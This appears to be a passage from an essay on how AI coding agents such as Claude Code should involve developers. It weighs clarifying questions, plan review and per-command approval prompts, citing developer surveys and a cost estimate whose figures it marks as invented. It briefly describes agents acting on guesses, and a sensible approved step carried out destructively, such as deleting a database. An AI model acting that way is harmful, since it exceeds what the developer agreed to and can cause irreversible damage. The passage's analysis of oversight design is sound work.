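An agent can ask a clarifying question instead of acting on a guess. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and those who had intervened over misunderstood tasks wanted this more often than those who hadn't (66% against 40%). Yet agents in the recorded sessions seldom asked. Claude Code's automatic mode, now the usual starting mode, nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, according to Anthropic. None of these studies tested whether more questions would reduce pushback, and an agent that asked about every detail could become as tiresome as one that requests permission for every command.

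### Where a developer's attention does most good

A rough calculation shows why command prompts are such a poor use of the developer's time. Suppose that she needs ten seconds to read a command properly and that one in 1,000 is dangerous. Even if she never misses one, she spends 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, for each dangerous command she catches. That is too much if the damage would take ten minutes to undo, and very little if the command would delete a customer database. A plan might take her three minutes to read. If she wants to change 39% of plans, as Claude Code's users do, she spends about eight minutes for each change. (The reading times and the share of dangerous commands are invented.)

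Reviewing a plan also draws on knowledge that the developer has and the agent lacks, such as what the website is for and which mail service the company is about to drop. Reviewing a command mostly means working out its technical effects, which software can often do faster and without tiring. It therefore makes sense to let easily reversible commands run, have software screen the rest, and ask the developer to approve only actions that would be hard to undo, with the consequences explained. Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest that prompts should state whether and how the developer can reverse an action.

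Even with a good plan, an agent can run an unsafe command. It may meet an obstacle the plan didn't cover, or carry out a sensible step in a destructive way. A developer who approved "clean up the old test data" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent delete a particular database.

Questions are the easiest of these requests to answer, because the agent has already narrowed the decision to something the developer knows. But an agent can ask only about what it recognises as uncertain. If it confidently misreads her request, it won't ask her to clarify, though she can still find the misreading by reading its plan.
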